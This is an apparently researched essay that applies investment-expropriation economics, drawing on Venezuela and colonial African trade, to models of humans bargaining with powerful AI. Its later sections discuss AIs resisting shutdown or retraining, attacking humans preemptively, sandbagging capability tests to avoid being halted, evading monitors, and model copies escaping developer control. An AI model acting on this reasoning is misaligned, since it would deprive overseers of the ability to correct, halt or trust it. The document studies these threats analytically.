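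The courts cannot complete the sale without a licence from the US Treasury's sanctions office, and the government has repeatedly declined to tell them its position, according to Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026), a law firm update. The same office controls whether holders of a PDVSA bond can claim the Citgo shares that secure it. In November it postponed that right again, to 18 December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Delays Bondholder Seizure of Citgo* (2026).

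Creditors who began with a legal right therefore now depend on American foreign policy. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and Washington has since been directly involved in deciding who produces the country's oil. A government powerful enough to protect its own country's investors can also help to displace those of its rivals. MarineLink's *North American Blue Energy Partners to Take Over Some Venezuelan Oilfields* reports that a company in which the United States has rights to a 35 per cent stake was due to receive 14 projects, including five fields that Chinese companies had operated and one that a Russian company had operated.

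### Have treaties ended the obsolescing bargain?

Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells argued in 2021 that investment treaties have made the obsolescing bargain obsolete. If a treaty lets the investor claim damages whenever the host changes the terms, the original terms may last for the life of the project, even if they turn out to be very generous to the investor. The host would then have to get good terms before the investor builds, when the host's bargaining position is weakest.

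Venezuela is evidence against this argument, because the Dutch treaty had been in force since 1993 and did not stop Chávez. Seizures worldwide also rose again after 2006, when most of today's treaties already existed. But Vernon's bargain covers tax increases and rewritten contracts as well as seizures. A government that trades widely and owns property abroad may avoid these smaller changes too, for fear of an arbitration award it would have to pay. Sauvant and Wells's argument could therefore hold for many ordinary governments, though not for the few that carry out most seizures.

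Other researchers doubt that treaties matter much to investors. Johnson and Sachs (2016), in *The outsized costs of ISDS*, find no strong evidence that treaties raise investment. They point to the large investment flows between the United States and countries it has no such treaty with, including China, India and Brazil, and to a 2010 survey in which lawyers at large American multinationals said treaties played no significant role in investment decisions. Aisbett and colleagues did find an increase, but most of it disappeared after the first claim against a host country. This evidence is about whether companies invest, while Sauvant and Wells are concerned with what happens afterwards, when a company can sue under a treaty even if it ignored the treaty when it invested.

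Hajzler and Rosborough's study for the Bank of Canada finds that weaker protection of foreign investors goes with more expropriation where people see the government as highly corrupt. The abstract says that stronger protection goes with more expropriation in these countries, which would be a more direct objection, but it seems to have the direction wrong. In the results, a higher score for investment risk means weaker protection, and the introduction's description of the finding matches the results.

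The estimates match the direction of the effect described in the abstract only for the least corrupt countries. At a corruption score of 1 out of 6, each extra point of investment risk is associated with about 36 per cent fewer seizures, but this result is too uncertain to rely on. The risk rating also measures how well contracts are enforced, whether investors can take profits home and whether they are paid on time. It does not measure treaties, so the study is weak evidence for or against their effectiveness.

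A stronger objection is that states can leave treaties. Buzdugan uses parliamentary records and interviews to show that South Africa ended its treaties with several European countries after Italian investors had brought claims against it. States terminated or renegotiated at least 42 bilateral treaties in 2020, although most were between members of the European Union. Many treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten years or more after they end, so a host cannot usually escape a claim by withdrawing just before a seizure, but it can still remove protection from later investors. Buzdugan argues that companies helped to provoke this reaction by suing, so investors may weaken the system each time they use it.

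### Protection without an enforcer

Treaties and arbitration awards would lose most of their force if no foreign court or government helped enforce them. An investor could publicise an award but not use it to seize property such as a refinery. An insurer could still compensate the firm, but because it could not recover the money from the host, the insurance would give the host no added reason not to expropriate.

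Building in stages, finishing the product abroad and bringing in new designs would still work, because the firm can withhold all of these itself. They would fail only if the host no longer wanted them or could get them elsewhere. Know-how protects the firm without help from courts only in some cases. A firm that depends on patents or trademarks needs courts to stop the host from copying its products or using its brands. A firm that depends on secrets and skilled staff can manage without courts as long as the secrets stay secret and the staff will leave when asked.

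Venezuela's creditors are now using both kinds of leverage. ConocoPhillips' chief executive has put recovering the company's money ahead of drilling new wells, according to Bloomberg Law's *ConocoPhillips Wants Venezuelan Payback Before Drilling for Oil* (2026). ExxonMobil, which also lost assets under Chávez, called the country "uninvestable" in January 2026. Venezuela then rewrote its petroleum law to give private companies more control, and in November ExxonMobil signed a preliminary agreement to look at new projects, as NPR's *Oil giant ExxonMobil left Venezuela years ago. Now it's considering a return* (2026) reports. Venezuela's need for foreign capital probably contributed to the new law, but so did American pressure after Maduro's capture, and their effects are hard to separate.

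Offshore Engineer's *Eni's Venezuela Expansion Opens Path to Recover $2.3B Debt* (2026) reports that by agreeing to expand in Venezuela, the Italian company Eni improved its chances of recovering the more than $2.3 billion the country owes it. Offering something Venezuela still wants may get Eni paid sooner than a court case would. But this requires Eni to put more capital within reach of a government that has not yet paid its debts.

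## Models in which humans can only withhold future output from AI

An investor that can get no help from the courts can still withhold whatever it has not yet supplied. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks whether humans could protect themselves from a far more powerful AI in the same way. The AI takes the place of the host state, because it can seize whatever humans have made, and humans take the place of the investor. In the hardest cases, humans' only leverage is that they can withhold future output.

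An artificial superintelligence is an AI system whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. The one in Thompson's model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal might be to make paperclips, for example, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson argues that it would look for the way to get zinc that uses the fewest resources, and that this is not always theft. Many writers on AI instead expect such a system simply to take what it wants and leave humanity ruined. The model has four cases, each meant to put humans in a weaker position than the one before.

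### Sanctions and rival AIs

Humans begin with enough power to punish theft. If the AI steals zinc, they can either ignore the theft or take the zinc back and punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, then to buy the zinc, and least like to steal and be punished. Suppose humans lose 30 from a theft and 10 from punishing it. They will punish theft, so the AI buys the zinc. If they lose only 5 from the theft, they will ignore it, so the AI steals.

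Thompson accepts this second outcome because societies also tolerate crimes that would cost too much to prevent. But an AI could steal 5 repeatedly. Ten such thefts would take 50 from humans, although none is worth punishing by itself, much as a host state can take most of a mine's value through a series of small measures. Humans might punish the first theft to deter the rest, but a game with only one theft leaves out this possibility.

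In the next case, the AI is too strong for humans to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas, and humans can move part of their production there. Each year the local AI can either steal everything or "skim", taking little enough that people stay. If it steals, people leave for good and its later income falls, so a patient AI skims.

This protection requires a rival that takes less than the local AI would. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent or be better at stealing. It might also take little from newcomers to attract them. But once the newcomers have built homes and workshops in its area, that investment is sunk, and the rival can demand more.

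For the threat of withholding future output to work, humans also have to be able to take their production with them, which they can't do with a zinc mine. Suppose the AI could steal 100 this year or skim 30 every year, and half of the output comes from an automated mine. If it stole, everyone would flee, but it would still collect 50 a year from the mine. It would therefore steal no matter how patient it was, unless it could skim more than 50 a year without driving people away.

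### A monopolist with a lasting interest in human output

If humans have nowhere to go, the AI has a monopoly over them. Here Thompson applies the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to keep collecting from the same people has an "encompassing interest" in their prosperity. The AI can either take everything now, which leaves people with little reason to produce later, or tax them lightly enough that they keep working.

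Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, and s the smaller amount it gets in each later year from people it has robbed. Let T be the yearly tax, which lies between the two, and δ the AI's discount factor. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI taxes if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and therefore

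δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing, and the denominator is how much its income would fall after a theft. The condition has the same form as Thomas and Worrall's condition for a host that can produce without the investor, with s/(1 − δ) as the value of producing alone.

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the discount factor must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

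| AI's discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of stealing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75 | 107.5 | steals |
| 0.74 | 115.4 | 114.2 | taxes |
| 0.90 | 300 | 145 | taxes |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. But the risk of losing power lowers its effective discount factor, as it does for a president who may soon leave office. An AI might value next year's tax at 0.99 of this year's but see a 30 per cent chance that a rival or a successor will replace it by then. Its effective discount factor is then only about 0.69, which is low enough that it steals instead of continuing to tax.

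A patient AI won't necessarily keep the tax low either. It sets the rate, and has no reason to charge 30 if people would go on producing at 60. The higher tax also makes the condition easier to meet, since the discount factor need only be 40/95, or about 0.42. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if these raised their output over time. The model provides no similar reason to feed people who cannot work.

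Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by capping its share, to encourage people to produce more. The host in the one-year plant example would likewise have gained by making itself unable to expropriate, but it had no way to do so. An AI that nobody can punish would have the same difficulty getting people to believe its promise to limit itself.

People's stored wealth makes theft more tempting. If they also hold a stock of zinc worth 300 to the AI, S rises to 400 and the AI must have a discount factor of at least 370/395, or about 0.94, to refrain from stealing. The AI may also do better by taking the stock once and taxing people normally afterwards, an option the model leaves out. If people believed it would not take their stock again, they would keep producing, and the AI would be 300 better off than if it only taxed them. The AI's interest in future output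 protects existing wealth only to the extent that taking the wealth would reduce that output.

### Credit as a defence against bandits

In the last case, the AI has no lasting interest in humans. It meets them once and can take whatever they have. Thompson's solution comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century.

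Villages in the interior supplied ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Caravans of travelling traders, typically 70 or 80 people, collected these goods for European exporters on the Angolan coast. The caravans controlled the supply of firearms, so they were often stronger than the villages and could rob them. Villagers could not deter robbery by refusing to deal with the robbers again, because they could neither move away nor stop a caravan from coming back.

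Villagers could, however, decide how much ivory and rubber to collect before a caravan arrived. According to Leeson, they kept small stocks and had the traders pay in advance, then delivered the goods over months or years. Traders could therefore obtain far more by paying and waiting than by robbing the villagers.

Traders usually paid in advance with cloth, tobacco or alcohol, which the villagers soon used up, so a caravan could not recover its payment by force when it returned. The debt also gave traders an interest in the villagers' safety, because hunters who were killed could not deliver the ivory they owed. Leeson argues that traders therefore had reason to stop other caravans from attacking people who owed them goods.

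Credit worked less well for villages whose wealth was livestock and slaves, which they could not leave uncollected in the forest. Suppose a caravan would gain 100 from trade after a delay, 70 from robbing such a village and 60 from staying at home. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values the trade at 90, so it trades. One with a discount factor of 0.65 values it at 65, so it robs the village. If the village had held less than 60 to steal, the impatient caravan would have traded too.

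These villages often demanded tribute before they would trade. A caravan that planned to rob the village would not pay, but the patient one in the example could pay up to 20 and still gain more than it would by stealing. If four caravans in five were patient and each robbery cost a village 40, a tribute of 10 from each patient caravan would cover the village's losses on average. Leeson describes tribute as a risk premium, which patient traders paid because villagers could not tell in advance who would rob them.

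The evidence comes from about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. They rarely mention credit in reports from the first half of the century, when slaves were a major export, but often mention it in later reports, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. One would expect this if credit protected only goods that villagers could leave uncollected.

Another possible explanation for the change is that hunting elephants and gathering rubber took a long time, so people may have wanted an advance to live on even if they did not fear robbery. In the few earlier reports that mention credit, the villagers had lent to the traders, which would have been strange if they expected the traders to rob them. The reports show that weaker people traded on credit with stronger ones, but it is less clear how many robberies the credit prevented.

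### Paying humans before they produce

In Thompson's model, humans face the same choice as the villagers. They can produce a large stock of zinc or only what they need to live on. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. Several of the symbols now describe a single encounter.

- S is what the AI gets by stealing the large stock.
- E is what it gets from trade.
- I is what it gets by ignoring humans and using its time elsewhere.
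- s is what it gets by stealing the little that people keep for themselves.
- β is its discount factor for the delay between paying and receiving the zinc.

The payoffs rank S > E > I > s. If humans produce the large stock, the AI steals it, because S is greater than E. If they produce only for themselves, stealing is worth less than ignoring them. The AI can still pay for zinc that does not yet exist. It receives the benefit of trade after a delay, so the deal is worth βE to it, and it pays if βE ≥ I, or

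β ≥ I/E

If E is 50 and I is 40, the AI does not rob humans whatever its discount factor, and it pays them in advance if that factor is at least 0.8. At 0.9 the deal is worth 45 to the AI, more than the 40 it gets from ignoring humans. At 0.7 the deal is worth only 35, so the AI ignores humans and they live on what they produce for themselves.

The AI has no reason to steal the zinc once humans have produced it, because it has already paid for it. The remaining danger is that humans will take the payment and not work, in which case the AI takes their subsistence goods. Thompson concludes that humans always keep their promise, but in the model they get the same benefit from the deal whether or not they work. Suppose instead that working lowers their payoff by 20 and the AI can take only 5 from people who default. Humans would then gain by defaulting, and an AI that expected this would not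 pay. A harsher punishment or the prospect of further deals could restore trade, though the deal would then depend on more than credit.

The model's payoffs do not support Thompson's description of human welfare as worsening from one case to the next, because humans do better in the last case, credit, than under monopoly. Humans whom the AI pays in advance get their highest possible payoff, the same as when they can punish theft. Even those it ignores do better than those whom a monopolist taxes. In the credit case, humans can cut production before the AI can take anything, whereas the monopoly case gives them no decision to make.

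### What the AI has to want

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. But this conclusion holds only for an AI that wants human output more than the alternatives open to it.

In the credit example, E was 50 and I was 40. If the AI finds another use for its time worth 48, it will pay in advance only if its discount factor is at least 0.96. If the alternative is worth more than 50, the AI will never pay in advance. The monopolist's decision depends on its alternatives in the same way. If seizing the mines would let it earn 35 a year with its own machines, it would seize them however patient it was, because a tax would bring in only 30.

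Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle that a party gains by specialising where it gives up least. Suppose an hour of the AI's attention could yield either 100 units of zinc or a design worth 1,000 units, while an hour of human work yields one unit of zinc. The AI gains more by designing things and leaving the zinc to humans, even though it is far better at both. But the argument only works if the AI must choose between using its own attention and using human work. If it can build a simple machine that produces five units an hour from the same ore and electricity, humans have to compete with the machine.

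The credit case also requires the AI to leave people alone if they produce only for themselves. Thompson justifies this assumption by arguing that the energy and attention needed to steal from them would earn more elsewhere. But people who live at subsistence still occupy land. If a village worth only 5 to a thief stands on ore worth 60 to the AI, the AI gains more by taking the land than by trading with the villagers (45) or ignoring them (40). The villagers cannot withhold the ore, because it was there before they did any work.

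Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and suggests that humans could pay it to stop. But such an AI may not want anything they could offer.

The order of the AI's payoffs also changes between the cases. With rival AIs or a monopolist, the order is S > T > s > E, so the AI gains less from honest trade than from taking what discouraged people still produce. In the credit case, it gains far more from trade than from stealing what people keep for themselves. The two orders are consistent because the symbols describe different situations, but the result depends on the change. If trade were worth only 4 and people's subsistence goods were worth 5, as the earlier order allows, the AI would never pay for zinc, even if it had lost its lasting interest in humans.

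Finally, credit protects only what humans have not yet produced. An AI can wait for zinc that people have not yet mined, but if they have already given it their factories, computers and scientific knowledge, it does not need to pay for them again. Credit also fails if the AI can force people to work. In west central Africa, credit gave villagers little protection against raiders who wanted to enslave them. In Thompson's model, people can refuse to produce, but an AI that can overpower every government might find a way around that refusal.

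### Rights that would let AIs trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lets humans attack AI systems as well as withhold future output from them. It considers systems that pursue goals humans do not share, can anticipate what humans will do, and are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control. It excludes weaker systems, which humans can reliably control. It also excludes systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because they might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

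The article argues that current law pushes the two sides towards conflict. The company that made an AI system owns it and may delete or retrain it. A system that shares 80 per cent of its owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 per cent, so the owner wants to replace the less aligned system. That system could not then achieve its own goals, so it has reason to resist, and governments would probably help the company. The company benefits from shutting the system down, but everyone shares the risk that it will fight back.

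Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side moves once, choosing to attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

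If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AI gets more by attacking, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

In one version of the game, humans respect an AI's legal right not to be shut down but still exploit its work. The AI gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it rebels, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to change course. This peace depends on the exploitation, because if humans stopped exploiting the AI, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

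Salib and Goldstein show that this peace also depends on the exact payoffs. The AI must get more than 1,000 to obey, and humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so together they need more than 4,000. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is not enough to satisfy both.

The article's main proposal is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach. But they could make many small exchanges, such as computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and an attack would end all future exchanges.

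The payoffs in the table illustrate how this might change the outcome. Suppose peaceful trade would bring each side an extra 250 a year, worth 2,500 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Peace is then worth 5,500 to each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If trade brought only 150 a year, peace would be worth 4,500 and each side would still attack. Even at 250, a side that expects an attack does better to fight, since it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by staying peaceful. Peace in this example therefore also requires each side to have reason to expect it from the other.

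Property would also give an AI something to lose. Salib and Goldstein point out that a fine cannot deter a system that already expects humans to destroy it. If the AI owns computers and has profitable contracts, a court can punish a smaller offence by taking some of them away.

An AI that needs nothing from humans gains nothing from trading with them, so these rights would not give it a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, argue that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable even to systems that are better at everything, so they do not rule out every superintelligence. Their proposal therefore depends on the same continuing need for humans, even though they study AIs that humans still have some chance of defeating.

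### Humans as the party that confiscates

Human law would create the AI's rights, and humans could abolish them. Salib and Goldstein raise this danger for the right not to be shut down. Humans might promise an AI this right to keep it from attacking, then break the promise, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger and wanted to act before it did. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts largely avoid the problem because humans gain from keeping them, whereas they only lose by honoring a right not to be shut down.

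That argument is strongest while the AI still has much to supply. Once it has handed over the cure for a cancer, humans can keep using the cure without it, and they can seize its computers. In the example where trade was worth 2,500 to each side, humans gained 500 more from peace than from attacking. If the AI had since accumulated computers worth another 1,000 to humans, an attack would be worth 6,000 and they would no longer keep the peace. The AI would then be like Chile's copper companies, with valuable property in place and little left to withhold. Like the African villagers, an AI that expected this could keep little that humans could seize and ask for payment before it delivered.

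## How human leverage shrinks as AI needs humans less

Withholding future work protects humans only while an AI has a use for that work. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks how much an AI has to need people for trade to leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. Biologists call a relationship that benefits two species a mutualism, and some economists and heads of AI companies have hoped that humans and AI will have a lasting one. Mohseni argues that trade cannot sustain such a relationship once AI can do without people.

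### Better than no deal, but worse than before

The argument depends on the difference between two standards. The no-interaction baseline is what each side would have without the other, which for humans means what they had before AI. The disagreement point is what each side would have if they failed to reach a deal now. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point.

Suppose humans had 100 before AI and would fall to 60 if cooperation broke down, either because they lost a fight or because the AI outbid them for land and energy. They would accept a deal worth 70, even though it leaves them 30 worse off than if AI had never existed. A company that has already built its plant can likewise accept a deal that leaves it worse off than if it had never invested.

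Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources between humans and the AI, and human leverage depends mainly on three measures.

- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. It is 0 if the AI depends on humans completely and 1 if it does not need them at all.
- The share humans need, h, is the share of resources that would leave them as well off as before AI.
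- The cost humans can impose if bargaining fails, γ, is a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation.

Human welfare in the model is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held everything and s was 1, so sx was 1. If AI makes resources five times as productive, humans need only a fifth of them to be equally well off, because sx is still 5 × 0.2 = 1. In this formula, h, the share humans need to be as well off as before AI, is therefore 1/s.

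People also need a minimum share, m, to keep supplying labour and maintaining the institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. In this example, m is 10 per cent.

### When trade is enough

An AI that does not care about humans gives them resources only to keep its own output up. If it works alone, it has all the resources but produces only θ of its potential. If it leaves humans a share x of at least m, it works at full productivity with the remaining 1 − x. It gains from the deal if x is less than 1 − θ, and humans gain if x is more than h. A deal that benefits both is therefore possible only if

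θ < 1 − max(h, m)

With h at 20 per cent and m at 10 per cent, both sides can gain only if independence is below 0.8. Suppose the AI could produce 100 with human help and 70 alone. It could leave humans a quarter of the resources and still produce 75, so both sides would gain. If it could produce 85 alone, it would give up at most 15 per cent, less than the 20 per cent humans need. If AI made resources twenty times as productive instead of five, humans would need only 5 per cent to match their old welfare. The limit on independence would then be 0.9, because sustaining their work would still take 10 per cent.

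The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI ten times as capable would produce 750 with human help and 700 alone, so it would have the same reason to trade. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that more capable AI will also be more independent. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, the AI might never stop depending on them.

The gain from cooperation plays the same role here as the gap between a joint project and the host's outside option did for a foreign investor. But Mohseni's condition assumes that both sides keep the deal. If the AI could take a whole year's output once humans had done their work, and then produce alone, the investor's limit would apply and humans could get at most δ(1 − θ), where δ is the AI's discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, humans can get their 20 per cent only while independence, θ, is no higher than about 0.78. So as long as a patient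 AI needs people, it is almost as safe to deal with as one bound by a contract.

The ability to impose costs on the AI gives humans a second kind of leverage. An uncaring AI will leave humans better off than before only if

h < 1 − θ + γ

| AI's independence | Most it would give up for human help | Loss humans must also be able to threaten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | none |
| 0.7 | 30% | none |
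| 0.8 | 20% | any loss at all |
| 0.9 | 10% | over 10% of potential output |
| 1.0 | nothing | over 20% of potential output |

A fully independent AI would therefore leave humans the share they need only if humans could destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. That gets harder as the AI grows. If humans can destroy 30 units of output, they threaten 30 per cent of what an AI could produce if its potential output is 100 units, but only 15 per cent if it is 200. Mohseni does not count a peace that rests on this threat alone as mutualism, since the AI would do better without humans. The AI would also have good reason to disable whatever humans were threatening it with.

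### Who gets the gains

Humans can get poor terms even when a deal is possible. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is greater. In the example, a 10 per cent share leaves humans with about 62 per cent of their former welfare. They would accept this from an AI that depends on them completely if a breakdown would reduce their welfare by more than 38 per cent.

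Bargaining power in the model covers advantages such as patience and speed of action. Mohseni traces one path on which humans need a third of resources, so trade could in principle sustain them until the AI's independence reached 0.67. Trade instead fails to sustain them at about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power rises too. Across 16,384 combinations of assumptions, the condition for a good deal held in 62 per cent, but humans got one without any care from the AI in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

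Competition among AIs for human partners would raise humans' share, but to no more than 1 − θ, because no AI would bid more than human help is worth to it. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, relies on comparative advantage, which has the same limit. It may ensure that human work adds something, but humans will be as well off as before only if their work adds more than the share they need.

Humans also compete with one another. If an AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, each group will undercut the others until it gets only what it would have without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Only suppliers that nobody can undercut, such as one group that controls all the advanced chips, keep their leverage. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs and stays above its baseline without any care from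 the AI until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs a great deal of care from the AI when independence is only 0.5. But he assumes the others have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. Without those two assumptions, they too would need no care at 0.5.

### What would have to replace leverage

Once trade and threats are gone, humans keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, the weight must exceed

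κ/(κ + s/e)

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and e is about 2.718. With s at 5, the required weight is about 0.84 when κ is 10, 0.98 when it is 100 and 0.998 when it is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units, but in any units the weight approaches 1 if a more capable AI always finds more valuable uses for resources. Mohseni calls this assumption the premise of insatiable goals. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's, the weight stays at 0.84.

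Aligned AIs also have to survive competition from misaligned ones. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 20 per cent of resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, so the misaligned ones can grow faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of what those hold, the average penalty is 25 per cent. That is more than the 20 per cent aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs die out. If monitors catch only 30 per cent, the average penalty falls to 15 per cent and misaligned AIs spread. If the monitors are themselves AIs drawn from the same population, even the system that catches half fails once more than a fifth of that population is misaligned.

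### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Humans can still stop the transition to a more independent AI while it is under way. Suppose humans now get 60 a year and the AI gets 40, and a more capable, independent AI would produce 1,000. Both would gain if humans received 100 of that and the AI kept the rest. But the two sides settle the new terms after the AI has become stronger, when it might have to offer humans only 20. Humans who foresee this stop the transition and keep their 60, which leaves the AI with 40 instead of 900.

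The AI would like to promise the 100 in advance, but a party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Political scientists use the same commitment problem to explain why a declining state may go to war. Vernon's host state had the same problem, because its bargaining power grew after the company had built there. If a commitment device did bind the AI to its promise, humans would halt the transition only when no deal could make both sides better off. Mohseni points out that the device would have to bind a party that may later outthink its enforcers. The two sides also have to bargain over the device itself, so humans should negotiate it while they can still halt the transition.

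An AI that cares moderately about humans can make them more likely to halt a transition that could have benefited both sides. In Mohseni's two-period example, they do this in 65 per cent of cases if the AI gives their welfare no weight. The share rises to 86 per cent at a weight of 0.8, because the AI already treats humans well enough that they have more to lose, and falls to zero at 0.998.

Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has reason to do badly on their tests on purpose. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it, and tests expose hidden ability 60 per cent of the time. Hiding then works 40 per cent of the time and is worth 40 on average, so the AI will hide its ability if it loses less than 40 by doing so. In this model, an aligned AI has the same reason to hide, so hiding is not evidence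 of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against making capability the only trigger for a halt.

### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, have survived even though most of their genes moved to the cell's nucleus. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner lasts only while the stronger one needs it or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Other domestic animals have done better, but on terms their owners set.

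Others expect growth to shrink the share of an AI's resources needed to support humans until the AI would hardly notice it. Mohseni accepts that growth reduces how much an AI has to care about humans to support them, but an AI that does not care at all still loses output on any resources it leaves to them, and the small size of that loss gives it no reason to accept it.

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their aims openly and have less reason to deceive people. Mohseni also credits him with arguing that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who care only about consumption takes few resources, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by harming them. Mohseni agrees that the argument holds for such people. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from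 humans, humans keep what they already had when bargaining fails.

An AI that doesn't need human labour has one less motive for harming people, because it has no reason to force them to work. But it may still want what they own, such as the ore under the village in the earlier example. Barnett's argument is convincing for an AI that wants a fixed amount of energy and can find it elsewhere, but much weaker for one that can always use more.

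Mohseni adds that people may value being able to correct an AI. Correction gets in the way of even a modest goal, so an AI has to care about people to accept it, and has to care more as oversight improves. Suppose control counts for a fifth of people's welfare and the AI has achieved 80 per cent of its goal. If it faces a 10 per cent chance of correction, it has to give human welfare a weight of about 0.29 before it will accept oversight. At a 50 per cent chance, the weight rises to 0.67.

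Mohseni argues that law can protect people from an AI that does not care about them only if somebody enforces it. Once humans have no leverage, enforcement would have to come from another AI, whose own attitude to humans then matters, or from a constraint built into the first AI, which is a kind of alignment.

### What humans have handed over and what they still supply

People's past contributions to an AI give them leverage only if they can take them back. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI needs, including labour, chips and power, still requires humans. Humans can still withhold part of many contributions, but can no longer withhold the rest.

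| Contribution | Already handed over | Still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Copies outside the developer's control | Computing for copies the developer runs |
| Data and research | Everything published or already used in training | New experiments and unpublished results |
| Land, factories and other assets | Whatever the AI controls | Parts and repairs |
| Chips | Those in data centres the AI controls | Replacements and better designs |
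| Electric power | Power stations the AI controls | Electricity from the human grid, fuel and repairs |
| Permission to run | Permission that nobody can enforce any longer | Permission that a developer or state can still withdraw |

A trained model is information, so a copy that leaves its developer's computers is very hard to recover, and deleting the developer's own copy does not affect it. While all copies remain on computers that the developer controls, humans can still stop the model from running, so they have not handed it over for good.

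Chips last for years, so refusing to supply more would work slowly. If a fifth of an AI's remaining chips failed each year, a boycott would cut its computing power by 20 per cent after one year and by about 59 per cent after four. Cutting off electricity would stop the AI at once, unless it had its own supply. Repair matters most where an AI already holds durable equipment, because the equipment would eventually stop working without repair. Mohseni names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing.

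An AI needs all of these inputs together. If it has its own chips and technicians but no electricity, it produces nothing, so the suppliers of a single essential input may keep a lot of leverage after people have handed over everything else. They lose that leverage once the AI replaces that input.

### AI's share of the work in 2026

The AI company Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how far AI can do without human labour in AI development. In June 2026, the company said that human review of code had become the constraint on its work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the company's stock market filing that, by September, its Claude models were writing more than 90 per cent of contributions to its code. Engineers now spend more of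 their time directing and checking Claude's work. The company still needs people, since its staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

Research has moved the same way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area where Claude identified a problem, solved it and put the solution into use without human involvement.

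Mohseni's measure of independence is what an AI could produce if people stopped helping. That may be very different from its share of the tasks, so the 26 per cent should not be read as an independence of 0.26. If a project has 100 essential steps and AI can do only 99 of them, AI produces nothing alone. But if the last step is a review that accounts for only a tenth of the result's value, AI could produce 90 per cent of the value without people. The 26 per cent also describes research at only one company, which other people still supply with chips and power.

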